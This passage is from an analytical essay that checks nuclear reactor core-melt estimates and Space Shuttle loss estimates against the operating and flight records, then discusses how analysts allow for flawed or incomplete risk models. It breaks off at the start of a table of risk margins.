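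The industry's figure of one in 1,300 is about 15 times WASH-1400's central estimate. Most of that figure comes from Three Mile Island, so it shouldn't carry too much weight. But even without that accident, the Browns Ferry fire and Rancho Seco, INPO's numbers still gave about one in 8,300, more than twice WASH-1400's rate.

Science Applications asked a second team of its own staff to review the study. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, thought the method was good enough for ranking events but did not trust the overall figure as an absolute frequency. Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, told reactor licensing boards that the study was not an NRC position and that changes the NRC had already required should deal with about 85% of the risk in it.

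The three worst events account for roughly that 85%, and the two sides disagreed about how to treat them. Minogue's staff found that the precursor results and ordinary plant assessments were "not inconsistent" once they left those events out, on the assumption that the fixes had worked. Leaving out the Browns Ferry fire may be reasonable if the aim is to predict another fire like it. But any industry's record looks better without its worst events, and the next serious event will probably have a different cause. It seems safer to discount each event only to the extent that the fix prevents it from happening again.

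Plant assessments published up to early 1983 averaged about one core damage accident in 3,300 reactor-years (0.3 per 1,000), six times the 1975 WASH-1400 estimate. After the reviews, the contractors lowered the precursor estimate slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. In 1983, the official estimate based on operating experience was therefore about 4 to 12 times the official estimate based on models.

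Bad figures for single steps can't fully explain this gap. Robert Bernero of the NRC told the commissioners in 1982 that small leaks of coolant were about ten times as common as WASH-1400 had assumed. But many of the other rates were within a factor of ten of WASH-1400's, though some fell outside its narrow ranges. Minogue's staff thought the main causes were correlated failures and subtle interactions that the models couldn't represent.

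### Was WASH-1400 too pessimistic?

Before the precursor study, the power industry had argued that WASH-1400 erred in the opposite direction, by overestimating risk. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) accepted most of what the Lewis group had said but disagreed with its refusal to say whether the numbers were too high or too low. EPRI concluded that WASH-1400's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. It thought that, at worst, WASH-1400 was too optimistic by a factor of slightly less than 4.

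If WASH-1400's stated uncertainty is right, its mean was about one melt in 12,000 reactor-years. Dividing that rate by 12 gives about one in 150,000. At the lower rate, the expected number of melts in 15,000 reactor-years worldwide would be 0.1, and the chance of three or more would be about one in 6,500. American plants alone would have had only a 3% chance of a melt in 4,300 reactor-years.

EPRI's worst case was much closer to operating experience than its best guess. That worst case, four times WASH-1400's central estimate, is one melt in 5,000 reactor-years, the same rate as three accidents in 15,000. If each melted core counts separately, the observed rate is higher still. The evidence against the factor of 12 is therefore quite strong, unless one excludes both foreign accidents and treats Three Mile Island as a fluke.

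The engineers behind the claim weren't careless, and some of their reasons still look sound. WASH-1400 did contain cautious assumptions, and it gave operators little credit. But the engineers had no way to quantify the factors that would have raised its estimate. Science Applications wrote both the EPRI report and the precursor study, for different clients and within a few years of each other. The EPRI report said the estimate was 12 times too high, while figures in the precursor study implied that it was at least 34 times too low.

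### Estimates made after Fukushima

International guidelines now recommend a core damage frequency of no more than one in 10,000 reactor-years at older plants and one in 100,000 at new ones, and many assessments report figures near the lower of these. Wheatley and colleagues note that a rate of one in 100,000 would have produced 0.15 core melts in 15,000 reactor-years, with an 86% chance of none. The chance of three accidents would have been about one in 2,000. This rules out such a low rate as an average over the whole history of nuclear power. It is only weak evidence about today's plants, because most owners claim the low figures only for reactors with decades of improvements.

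Wheatley and colleagues estimated current risk from accident precursors. For American plants, they used the NRC's probabilities. For other countries, they had to convert scores on the International Nuclear Event Scale, a rough public measure of severity, into probabilities, so those results are much less precise.

| Region | Near misses only | With major accidents |
|---|---|---|
| United States, all years | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,100 |
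| United States, since 1980 | 1 in 17,000 | no major accident |
| Canada and northern and western Europe | 1 in 9,100 | no major accident |
| Japan, South Korea and India | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 740 |
| Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 1,100 |

(The last figure for Japan, South Korea and India also includes the near miss at Fukushima Daini, a few kilometres down the coast from Daiichi, where one surviving power line helped the staff save four reactors.)

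The American figure since 1980 is close to WASH-1400's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. That estimate may therefore have been decent for the reactors that existed after Three Mile Island but poor for the ones Rasmussen's team studied.

The Asian figures are a reason to be careful with that conclusion. Without the events of March 2011, the near misses in Japan, South Korea and India suggest a rate of about one in 7,100, not far from western Europe's. Including that month's tsunami makes the estimated rate nearly ten times higher. An analyst using this method in 2010 would have had little warning, because a plant doesn't have many small tsunamis before it has a large one. American plants also face rare hazards, and 40 years without a disaster of this type is only modest evidence about an event that might happen once in 1,000 years.

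Using precursors to check risk models is also partly circular, because analysts use those same models to calculate how likely each near miss was to become an accident. If a model wrongly treats two backups as independent, it will underestimate that probability for every near miss that left the plant relying on them. Precursors provide a real check on how often trouble starts and which equipment fails first, but a much weaker one on what would have happened next.

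Wheatley and colleagues cite NRC work showing that the NRC's risk models omitted about 30% of the precursors in American plants between 2000 and 2010. If those events carried the same average risk as the others, adding them would raise an estimate by a factor of about 1.4. They might carry more, since engineers tend to defend a plant less well against events they haven't modelled.

### Official trends and the gap between industry and regulator

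The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. The overall number showed no significant trend within that decade, though precursors at boiling water reactors became less common. The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* in June 2026.

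Two of the 74 events accounted for about 65% of the total risk, and both were losses of grid power. Because two events contributed so much, the yearly total could jump or halve without any real change in safety. Hunter takes the lack of an upward trend as a sign that safety programmes are working. The data are consistent with that, but such small numbers could easily hide a moderate change. The number of precursors caused by emergency diesel generators did rise, reaching 16 in the last three years of the period. That equals the record set from 1990 to 1992, when the country had more reactors.

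Lochbaum compared the NRC's probability estimates with the industry's and found that the gap had barely narrowed. The industry's estimates averaged 11.8% of the NRC's for the ten worst events of 1969 to 1979 and 12.7% for ten serious safety violations since 2000.

His averages understate the change, however, because the first group includes Three Mile Island, which both sides scored as certain damage. Without it, the other nine cases average about 2%, so the typical gap shrank from about a factor of 50 to about a factor of 8. The NRC had also placed the later cases in its two most serious categories, which tends to select violations where its estimate was high. A factor of 8 is still uncomfortably large when both sides have the same plant records and decades of practice.

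### How much of the improvement is real?

The estimated risk at American plants fell by a factor of between 20 and 60. The revised precursor estimate for 1969 to 1979 was 13 to 35 per 10,000 reactor-years, and the figure from Wheatley and colleagues for the years since 1980 is 0.6.

Part of the drop comes from how analysts scored a few dramatic events. Without Three Mile Island, the Browns Ferry fire and Rancho Seco, the original estimate for the 1970s falls to about 7 per 10,000, roughly 12 times the later figure. Modelling could explain a good part of the rest. Applying INPO's assumptions to the same years lowered the total by a factor of four to seven. If the NRC's later models adopted similar assumptions, the real improvement might be only two- or threefold. That probably understates the improvement, because some of INPO's assumptions described real changes to the plants.

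A procedure called feed and bleed shows how hard it is to separate real safety improvements from changes in the analysis. If the steam generators stop removing heat, operators can pump water into the reactor and let it out through the relief valves. The NRC's preliminary estimate for 1980 and 1981 was one accident in 4,000 reactor-years, far below the 1970s figure, partly because the analysts now gave some credit for this procedure. Plants had always had the pumps and valves, but they had since written the procedure down and trained people to use it, so the credit partly reflected a real improvement and partly a possibility that the earlier analysts had ignored. Rasmussen sat on the three-person team that reviewed Minarick's second precursor report, which covered those two years, and its members essentially agreed with the contents.

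Other evidence depends less on the models. American plants changed their equipment, training and procedures after Three Mile Island, and shared failures have become about ten times rarer since the late 1990s. The owners of the Beznau plant in Switzerland spent half a billion dollars on safety systems in bunkers, and its calculated core damage frequency fell sharply.

Serious near misses have also become less common. In the 432 reactor-years up to 1979, Minarick and Kukielka found 52 events with at least a one in 1,000 chance of severe core damage. According to Hunter, only two events reached one in 10,000 between 2015 and 2024, a period of more than 900 reactor-years. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* now counts most faults as precursors from one in a million upwards, so a stricter threshold doesn't explain the fall. More generous scoring might explain some of it, but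 to explain it all, the estimated probabilities of nearly all the early events would have to shrink at least tenfold. It is much more plausible that dangerous combinations of failures have become rarer.

The accident count provides little evidence that the risk has fallen. American reactors had one core melt in 432 reactor-years up to 1979 and none in the next 3,440. If the risk had never changed, there would still be an 11% chance of the only melt falling in the earlier period. The later record rules out, at the 95% confidence level, only rates above about one melt in 1,150 reactor-years. Worldwide, reactors have run for about 6,000 reactor-years since Fukushima. At the accident rate up to Fukushima, the chance of no further accident in that period was better than one in four.

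More operating experience will improve estimates of the melt rate only slowly. Four hundred reactors running for another 25 years would add 10,000 reactor-years. The chance that none of them melts is 90% if the true rate is one melt per 100,000 reactor-years, and still 37% if it is one per 10,000. Those 25 years without a melt would therefore favour the lower rate by only about two and a half to one.

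## Space Shuttle estimates compared with the flight record

The Space Shuttle, NASA's reusable crewed spacecraft, failed often enough that people could check risk estimates against its flight record much sooner than they can for reactors. It flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights killed everyone aboard. Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003. Before the first accident, estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 100,000 per flight.

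### The Apollo calculation

NASA's distrust of such estimates dated from the 1960s. According to Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, a risk analysis for the Apollo Moon programme put the chance of success at "less than 5 percent". NASA's administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. Jones, who works at NASA, takes this account from a 1989 *IEEE Spectrum* article by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch, which is the best source for the figure, although they wrote it some twenty years after the event.

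Six of the seven Apollo crews that set out to land on the Moon did so, and all seven returned home. If each mission had had the estimated 5% chance of success, the chance of at least six successes would have been about one in ten million, so the estimate was far too pessimistic about the missions that flew. It may have been less wrong about the design at the time. Jones thinks that fear of failure, especially after a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967, made the engineers much more careful.

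Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, explain that the Apollo figures were wrong because analysts who were unsure how often each subsystem would fail entered cautious values instead of averages. If a mission needs 100 subsystems to work and each one fails three times in 1,000, the mission succeeds 74% of the time. If the analysts cautiously enter three in 100 for each subsystem, the calculated chance of success drops to 5%. Multiplying probabilities across many subsystems can therefore overstate a risk as well as understate it.

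To assess Shuttle risk, NASA relied mainly on lists of every way each part could fail. Any part whose failure could destroy the vehicle went on a critical items list, and flying with it required a waiver. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) found that these waivers mostly justified keeping the design as it was. The list grew from 2,369 items before the Challenger accident to 4,686 after NASA reviewed it, and it didn't show which items were the most dangerous.

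NASA had plenty of warning about the part that failed in the Challenger accident and didn't need a risk model to act on it. Jones argues that giving up risk analysis was the fundamental cause of the accident, because the Shuttle's designers accepted dangers whose total risk nobody had calculated, but this goes too far.

### Booster estimates before Challenger

NASA still needed some numerical risk estimates. It planned to use the Shuttle to launch Galileo, a Jupiter probe that carried plutonium, and had to know how likely a launch accident was to scatter the plutonium.

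The first of three studies Jones describes found that the greatest danger came from the two solid-fuel boosters, which helped lift the Shuttle for its first two minutes. Such rockets had failed about once in 40 launches. NASA set that record aside on the basis of "engineering judgment" and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues list these figures as the Wiggins analysis.

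The Air Force objected that the first study had collected failure data but disregarded it and assigned risk levels "apparently per sponsor direction". A second study concluded from the boosters' track record that about 1 in 100 was more realistic. A third study, by NASA's Johnson Space Center, gave 1 in 100,000. Benjamin and colleagues also list an analysis by Weatherwax that put the risk at 1 in 35, close to the historical failure rate.

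Some of the early studies used models, but Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that NASA required the analysts to treat its experts' opinions as data. Those experts estimated the probability of booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without formally analyzing the system. Using that figure, the analysts estimated that NASA would lose a Shuttle about once in several thousand flights. If the boosters destroy one flight in 50, a model that uses 1 in 100,000 leaves out most of the risk, even if the rest of the model is accurate.

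### Management's 1 in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

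The managers hadn't obtained their figure from a fault tree. Feynman quotes a February 1985 safety document in which NASA argued that the Shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. He couldn't tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

NASA also used the same figure of 1 in 100,000 for the boosters, for the main engines and for the whole Shuttle. These figures can't all be right, because if the boosters destroy one flight in 100,000 and the engines destroy another, the total risk is already 1 in 50,000, without counting the heat shield or the landing. A fault tree with a single OR gate would have exposed the contradiction. Management's error therefore shows what can happen when people assert a number without a model.

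The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about right, and it didn't come from a fault tree either. Estimates can also be checked against a record of past failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had to decide whether the Shuttle should carry explosives so that ground controllers could destroy it if it veered towards a city. He looked at nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 24. Many of these were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature rocket. He thought NASA might get the rate a little below 1 in 100 with special care, but doubted that 1 in 1,000 was possible.

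Each Shuttle had two boosters, which doubles the risk per flight. Challenger was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight, so NASA had used 50 boosters when one failed. That matches the rate of 1 in 50 that Feynman suggested for mature rockets, though one failure is too little data to distinguish it from 1 in 100 or 1 in 20.

### Four estimates for the main engines

Feynman wanted to know whether managers and engineers disagreed only about the boosters, so he also looked at the Shuttle's three liquid-fuel engines. He collected these estimates of the chance that they would cause a mission to fail:

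- NASA management: 1 in 100,000
- engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines: 1 in 10,000
- engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center: 1 in 300
- an independent engineer who advised NASA: 1 or 2 in 100

Feynman made his own estimate from test and flight records. The engines had run for about 250,000 seconds and had failed seriously about 16 times. Thirteen failures came in the first half of that time and only three in the second, so the engineers were clearly fixing problems. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. There were three engines, but the Shuttle could survive some failures, so he kept 1 in 500 as a minimum for the whole mission. Known but unfixed faults would add to that risk.

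Feynman (1987) described a meeting at Marshall where he asked three engineers and a manager to write down the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. All three engineers wrote about 1 in 200, a somewhat higher risk than the 1 in 300 in his appendix. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, and then revised this to a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure.

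The main engines never destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. The chance of such a record is 64% if the risk per flight is 1 in 300, and about 7% if it is 2 in 100. The record therefore counts somewhat against the independent engineer's higher figure of 2 in 100, though NASA improved the engines over the years. It can't rule out management's figure of 1 in 100,000. The better evidence against that figure is the 16 serious engine failures in running time equal to about 500 missions of one engine.

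### A "safety factor" for damaged seals

Each joint between the segments of a booster contained two rubber rings, called O-rings, to keep hot gas from escaping. On flight 51-C in early 1985, gas burned into a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it one full radius deep. NASA officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three.

Feynman objected that this misused the term "safety factor". Engineers may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, to allow for unexpected loads and flaws in the material. If an ordinary load then cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-ring design had failed in the same way, because the rings weren't supposed to burn at all.

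NASA also had a mathematical model of the damage, which assumed that the amount of rubber lost depended on heat raised to the power of 0.58. Analysts had chosen that exponent to fit data on a similar material. Some measurements were twice as high as the fitted curve and some were half as high, so damage of two-thirds of a radius was quite plausible from this error alone. The strength of the gas jet also depended on unpredictable holes in the putty around the seal.

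The model left out another way the seal could fail. When the booster ignited, the joint opened slightly, and the rubber had to spring back within a fraction of a second to fill the gap. Challenger launched at 29°F, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. At a public hearing, Feynman put a piece of the rubber in ice water and showed that it no longer sprang back. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had warned against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them.

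Johnson (2012), in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, lists problems with the booster seals on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, including the last ten. Despite these warnings, officials treated each safe landing as evidence that the next flight would be safe. Feynman compared this to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

A near-miss analysis like the one used for reactors would have given the opposite answer. If each of the 14 seal problems had even a 1 in 20 chance of destroying the Shuttle, the risk from the seals alone would be about 1 in 34 per flight. The 1 in 20 is only an illustration, but it would have to be some 3,000 times smaller to give management's figure. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite work by Stan Kaplan showing that the near misses before Challenger could have led to a much higher estimate.

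### How the rules for engine blades changed

Feynman found a similar pattern in the engines, where NASA kept relaxing its test for whether a part was safe to fly. NASA first adopted a rule from civil aviation, approving an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failing. Because technicians replaced parts so often, NASA then applied the rule to individual parts instead of whole engines.

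Turbine blades in the high-pressure fuel pump began to crack. Under American aviation rules, a crack counted as a failure, but NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds at full power, the point at which inspectors had found the earliest crack. This limit eliminated the safety factor of two.

About two-thirds of the turbine blade sets tested beyond the 1,375-second limit had cracks, and later tests found cracks as early as 1,150 seconds. Officials defended the limit by pointing to one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, more than twice the limit, which made the limit look cautious. Two other turbines that ran at least as long as that one had 17 cracked blades between them.

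Officials argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that their reasoning might be correct, since cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades, and no blade had broken. A new blade design also seemed to have stopped the cracking. However, a failure count is of little use for estimating risk if people narrow the definition of failure each time one occurs.

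By contrast, Feynman judged the checking of the Shuttle's flight software to be of the highest quality. A separate team tested the software as a hostile customer would, and managers hadn't relaxed the standards.

He was probably right about the process, but even this software contained dangerous errors. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, reports that more than 300 errors remained in the main flight program at the time of the Challenger accident. Engineers had found one of the most serious errors in 1984, about a month after a launch attempt in June. Under certain timing, the computers could send the commands to separate the boosters and fuel tank in a way that the hardware couldn't handle. Orr puts the chance of that timing at 1 in 6 for the June launch, which stopped six seconds before liftoff for another reason. If the error had occurred in flight,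 the crew might still have saved the Shuttle by switching to a backup program, but they would have had only about four seconds to do so.

### Estimates after Challenger

After the accident, NASA began funding probabilistic risk models, though many people there still thought the probabilities were too subjective. Two trial studies of individual systems found several important failure scenarios that the critical items list had missed. They also found that parts with backups could contribute as much as 30% of the risk, so a model limited to parts without backups would underestimate it. In one case, the backups themselves added a hazard, because each additional auxiliary power unit, which drove the Shuttle's hydraulics, was another possible source of leaking hydrazine, a flammable fuel.

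NASA then had to fund an independent assessment before it could launch Galileo. That study covered only the ascent and gave a median of 1 in 78 for an accident or an aborted flight. The first attempt to cover a whole mission came in 1995 and put the chance of losing the Shuttle and its crew between 1 in 76 and 1 in 230. Benjamin and colleagues give its central figure as 1 in 131, though they date the study to 1985, which looks like a misprint. A limited 1998 study gave 1 in 234, the most optimistic of the estimates made with full risk models.

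*2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, describes a much larger model to which almost 200 people eventually contributed. The model put the risk at 1 in 67 in 2006 and 1 in 85 in 2009, with a 90% range of 1 in 59 to 1 in 123 for the later figure. Most of the improvement came from changes NASA made after losing Columbia.

*A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems* (Williams, Ross and Nieberding) attributes much of the optimism of the 1990s estimates to their neglect of human causes, such as poor testing and missed warnings. That may be part of the explanation, but the 1995 study also omitted the danger that tiny meteoroids and orbiting debris posed to parts of the Shuttle other than the heat-shield tiles. In the 2009 model, such impacts were the largest single risk, at 1 in 277 per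 flight. Adding that to the 1995 figure of 1 in 131 would give 1 in 89, close to the 2009 total. This sum counts the risk to the tiles twice, so the true correction is somewhat smaller.

The Columbia accident was also partly foreseeable. During launch, insulating foam from the external fuel tank broke a hole in a carbon panel on the front edge of the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry. In the early 1990s, after debris had damaged some of the tiles on the Shuttle's underside, NASA commissioned a study of them. The study attributed about 10% of the total risk to the tiles and identified foam from the tank as a cause of damage. Paté-Cornell and Dillon described this link two years before the accident and pointed out that different NASA centres managed the tank and the tiles. The study had identified the source of the debris that destroyed Columbia, but not the panel that failed.

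### Two losses in 135 flights

The table shows how likely two or more losses in 135 flights would be if each estimate were correct for every flight.

| Estimate per flight | Who made it | Expected losses | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management, before Challenger | 0.001 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Wiggins analysis, optimistic end | 0.01 | 1 in 11,000 |
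| 1 in 1,000 | Wiggins analysis, pessimistic end | 0.1 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 35 | Weatherwax analysis | 3.9 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers, 1986 | 1.4 | 39% |
| 1 in 78 | Galileo study, late 1980s | 1.7 | 52% |
| 1 in 131 | First whole-mission study, 1995 | 1.0 | 28% |
| 1 in 234 | Limited study, 1998 | 0.6 | 11% |
| 1 in 85 | NASA's large model, 2009 | 1.6 | 47% |

Management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight was far too low, as even one loss was enough to show. At that rate, the chance of any loss in the first 25 Shuttle flights was 1 in 4,000. The Wiggins estimates also fit the flight record poorly.

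The flight record gives little basis for choosing among the other estimates. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68, with a 90% confidence interval from about 1 in 21 to 1 in 380. Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35 implies nearly four losses, but at that rate there was still a 26% chance of two or fewer. The 1998 estimate of 1 in 234 looks low, but only 42 flights followed it, and at that rate there was a 16% chance of losing at least one of them.

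The later estimates also benefited from knowledge of Challenger and, for the large model, of Columbia as well. Hamlin and colleagues write that their estimate of 1 in 85 agrees closely with the flight history. A model built after two accidents can hardly leave them out, so this agreement is weak evidence that the model includes the accidents still to come. The agreement would be more impressive if they had made the estimate in 1980, before either accident.

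### Recalculating the risk of the first flight

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the large model to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been. For each important flight, Hamlin modeled the Shuttle as it was then, but used everything NASA had learned in the following thirty years.

Published estimates of the risk on the first flight differ. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, cites a February 2011 newspaper report of an internal NASA study that put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. Orr cites a figure of 1 in 12 from Hamlin's paper, as do Benjamin and colleagues. The 1 in 12 figure is preferable because it comes from a published paper rather than a newspaper account of an internal study. By either figure, the first crew faced a risk thousands of times higher than management's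 estimate. By the end of the programme, the risk had fallen to 1 in 90.

Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps and barely improved over the first 25 flights, because nobody had fixed the main dangers. Engineers often expect steadier improvement as they gain experience with a new machine. The Challenger and Columbia accidents each showed NASA what to fix. Redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%, which would bring 1 in 10 down to roughly 1 in 17, and changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%.

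The risk also rose at times. The first four flights carried two astronauts in ejection seats. NASA then disabled the seats, and the estimated risk rose from 1 in 12 to 1 in 10. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank because of a government rule. More debris then struck the Shuttle, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. Hamlin also found that the risk could rise when managers traded some safety margin for better performance.

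These figures reflect hindsight, including information that no analyst had at the time. When Benjamin and colleagues removed what NASA had learned from the two accidents, the estimated risk for the flights just before Challenger fell to about a fifth of its original value. A thorough risk assessment in 1985 might therefore have given about 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 10.

Hindsight can also make an accident look more likely than it was. Benjamin and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to Hamlin's results, and summing the curve over all 135 flights gives between six and seven expected losses. The chance of two or fewer would then be only about 4%, so either NASA was lucky or the recalculated risks are somewhat too high. The curve is only an approximation. But if the early flights were as dangerous as Hamlin calculates, the average risk over the whole programme should have been much higher than the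 risk in 2009, which makes the close match between the 2009 estimate and the flight record harder to interpret.

John Shannon, the Shuttle programme manager in 2011, said of the real risk on the early flights that "there was no way to know at the time". That is fair if he meant that no one could have known the risk was 1 in 10, since even Weatherwax's estimate was less than a third of that. But Ullian had estimated 1 in 100 from the record of earlier rockets, which would have been enough to show that management's figure was badly wrong.

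## How analysts correct for what a model leaves out

Nobody can list the accident sequences missing from a model, but analysts can check how often similar estimates have been wrong, and by how much. Some allow for the chance that the whole argument behind an estimate is unsound. Others add a margin based on the record of earlier machines.

### The chance that the argument is unsound

A risk assessment gives the probability of an accident on the assumption that the assessment itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that anyone who uses the figure should also allow for the chance that it isn't. If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, then

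P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model puts the chance of an accident at one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the model is unsound, and if it is, the real risk is one in 1,000. The two parts of the sum are:

- model sound: 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.00000099
- model unsound: 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, or 11 times the model's figure, and 91% of it comes from the possibility that the model is unsound. Refining the model would hardly lower the total. If better data on pumps and valves brought the model's figure down to one in a billion, the total would still be 1.0 in 100,000.

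An unsound argument might also have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but point out that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. The correction matters much less for ordinary risks. The same allowance would change an estimate of 10% to 9.9%.

### Guessing the two new numbers

Ord and colleagues admit that nobody can accurately measure two of the numbers the formula needs. To estimate how often arguments are unsound, they looked at retractions of scientific papers. Biomedical journals retract about six papers in 100,000, but by one statistical estimate the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

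Biomedical papers are only a rough guide to reactor studies. But a reactor study has far more places where a mistake could go unnoticed, and Lewis and colleagues found it very hard to follow any single calculation through WASH-1400. A 1% chance of a serious flaw therefore seems too low an estimate for such a study.

Ord and colleagues suggest judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately:

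- **Theory:** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it.
- **Model:** The designers of an American nuclear bomb tested in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but had neglected the contribution of lithium-7.
- **Calculation:** NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

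The omission of the tsunami at Fukushima was a failure of the model, since engineers understood how waves flood buildings.

It is even harder to say how large the risk would be if the argument were unsound. In the example above, with a 1% chance of an unsound model, this guess largely determines the answer:

| Risk if the model is unsound | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
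| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 920,000 |

Engineers can sometimes get this number from experience. NASA management estimated that one Shuttle flight in 100,000 would end in disaster. A reviewer in 1985 might have allowed a 10% chance that this figure was baseless, and assumed that in that case the Shuttle would fail about as often as a mature solid-fuel rocket, or one time in 50. The total risk would then have been about one in 500, 200 times management's figure. That is still too low, because the chance that management's figure was baseless was much higher than 10%.

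### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in risks with no such record. For example, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in New York, might create a particle that turned the Earth into "strange matter". One group of physicists put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times their estimate.

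In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but nobody would be around to observe this if the Earth had been destroyed. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes a second safety analysis, which gave an upper limit of one in 5,000 under one set of assumptions. A critic found problems with the analysis, and the physicists changed the limit to one in 50,000.

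Both safety arguments were flawed, and the corrected limit was lower each time. Two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that the risk can be very small even when the safety argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues had no good way to estimate the risk given an unsound argument, and their conclusion that the Large Hadron Collider needed further review depends heavily on that estimate.

Analysts can partly correct for what a model leaves out by adding a second, independent argument for safety. Physicists gave three reasons why black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. The black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that got trapped in the Earth without destroying it. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already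 have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

This is redundancy applied to arguments, and like redundant pumps, the arguments can fail together. If each of three arguments has a 1% chance of being unsound, all three fail one time in a million if they are independent, but about one time in 1,000 if a tenth of the failures come from a shared mistake, such as a wrong theory of gravity. These are the same figures as for the three cooling trains.

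*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>. When an estimate is that small, practically all the risk comes from the chance that the physicists are wrong.

### Margins from earlier programmes

Benjamin and colleagues wanted a correction that NASA could use when checking a new spacecraft against a safety limit. They call the risks that a model omits or underestimates "unknown and underappreciated". They estimated the size of these risks by comparing the total risk of several past systems with the part that was known at the time.

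In the retrospective model, the Shuttle's total risk was about five times the known risk just before the Challenger accident and about three times the known risk before the 87th flight.

For other rockets, Benjamin and colleagues used launch records. Failure rates typically fell steeply over the early flights and then declined slowly. They in effect extended the slow decline back to the first flight, called that the known risk, and attributed the rest to unknown risks. For the Soviet Soyuz and its close relative Molniya, the fitted chance of failure on the first flight was 72% in total and 7% from known risks, a ratio of about 10. The ratio was about 3 for the American Atlas and 1 for Delta. Delta's designers had started from Thor, an older rocket that failed in five of its ten launches in its first year. They replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

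The world's three reactor accidents give a rate four times WASH-1400's estimate. The first 4,000 reactor-years alone, which included Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, give a rate ten times the estimate.

They used these cases to draw up a table of margins, expressed as multiples of the known risk, to add to that risk. A margin of 4, for example, makes the total five times the known risk.

| Margin, as a multiple of known risk | Conditions | Main evidence |
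|---|---|---|
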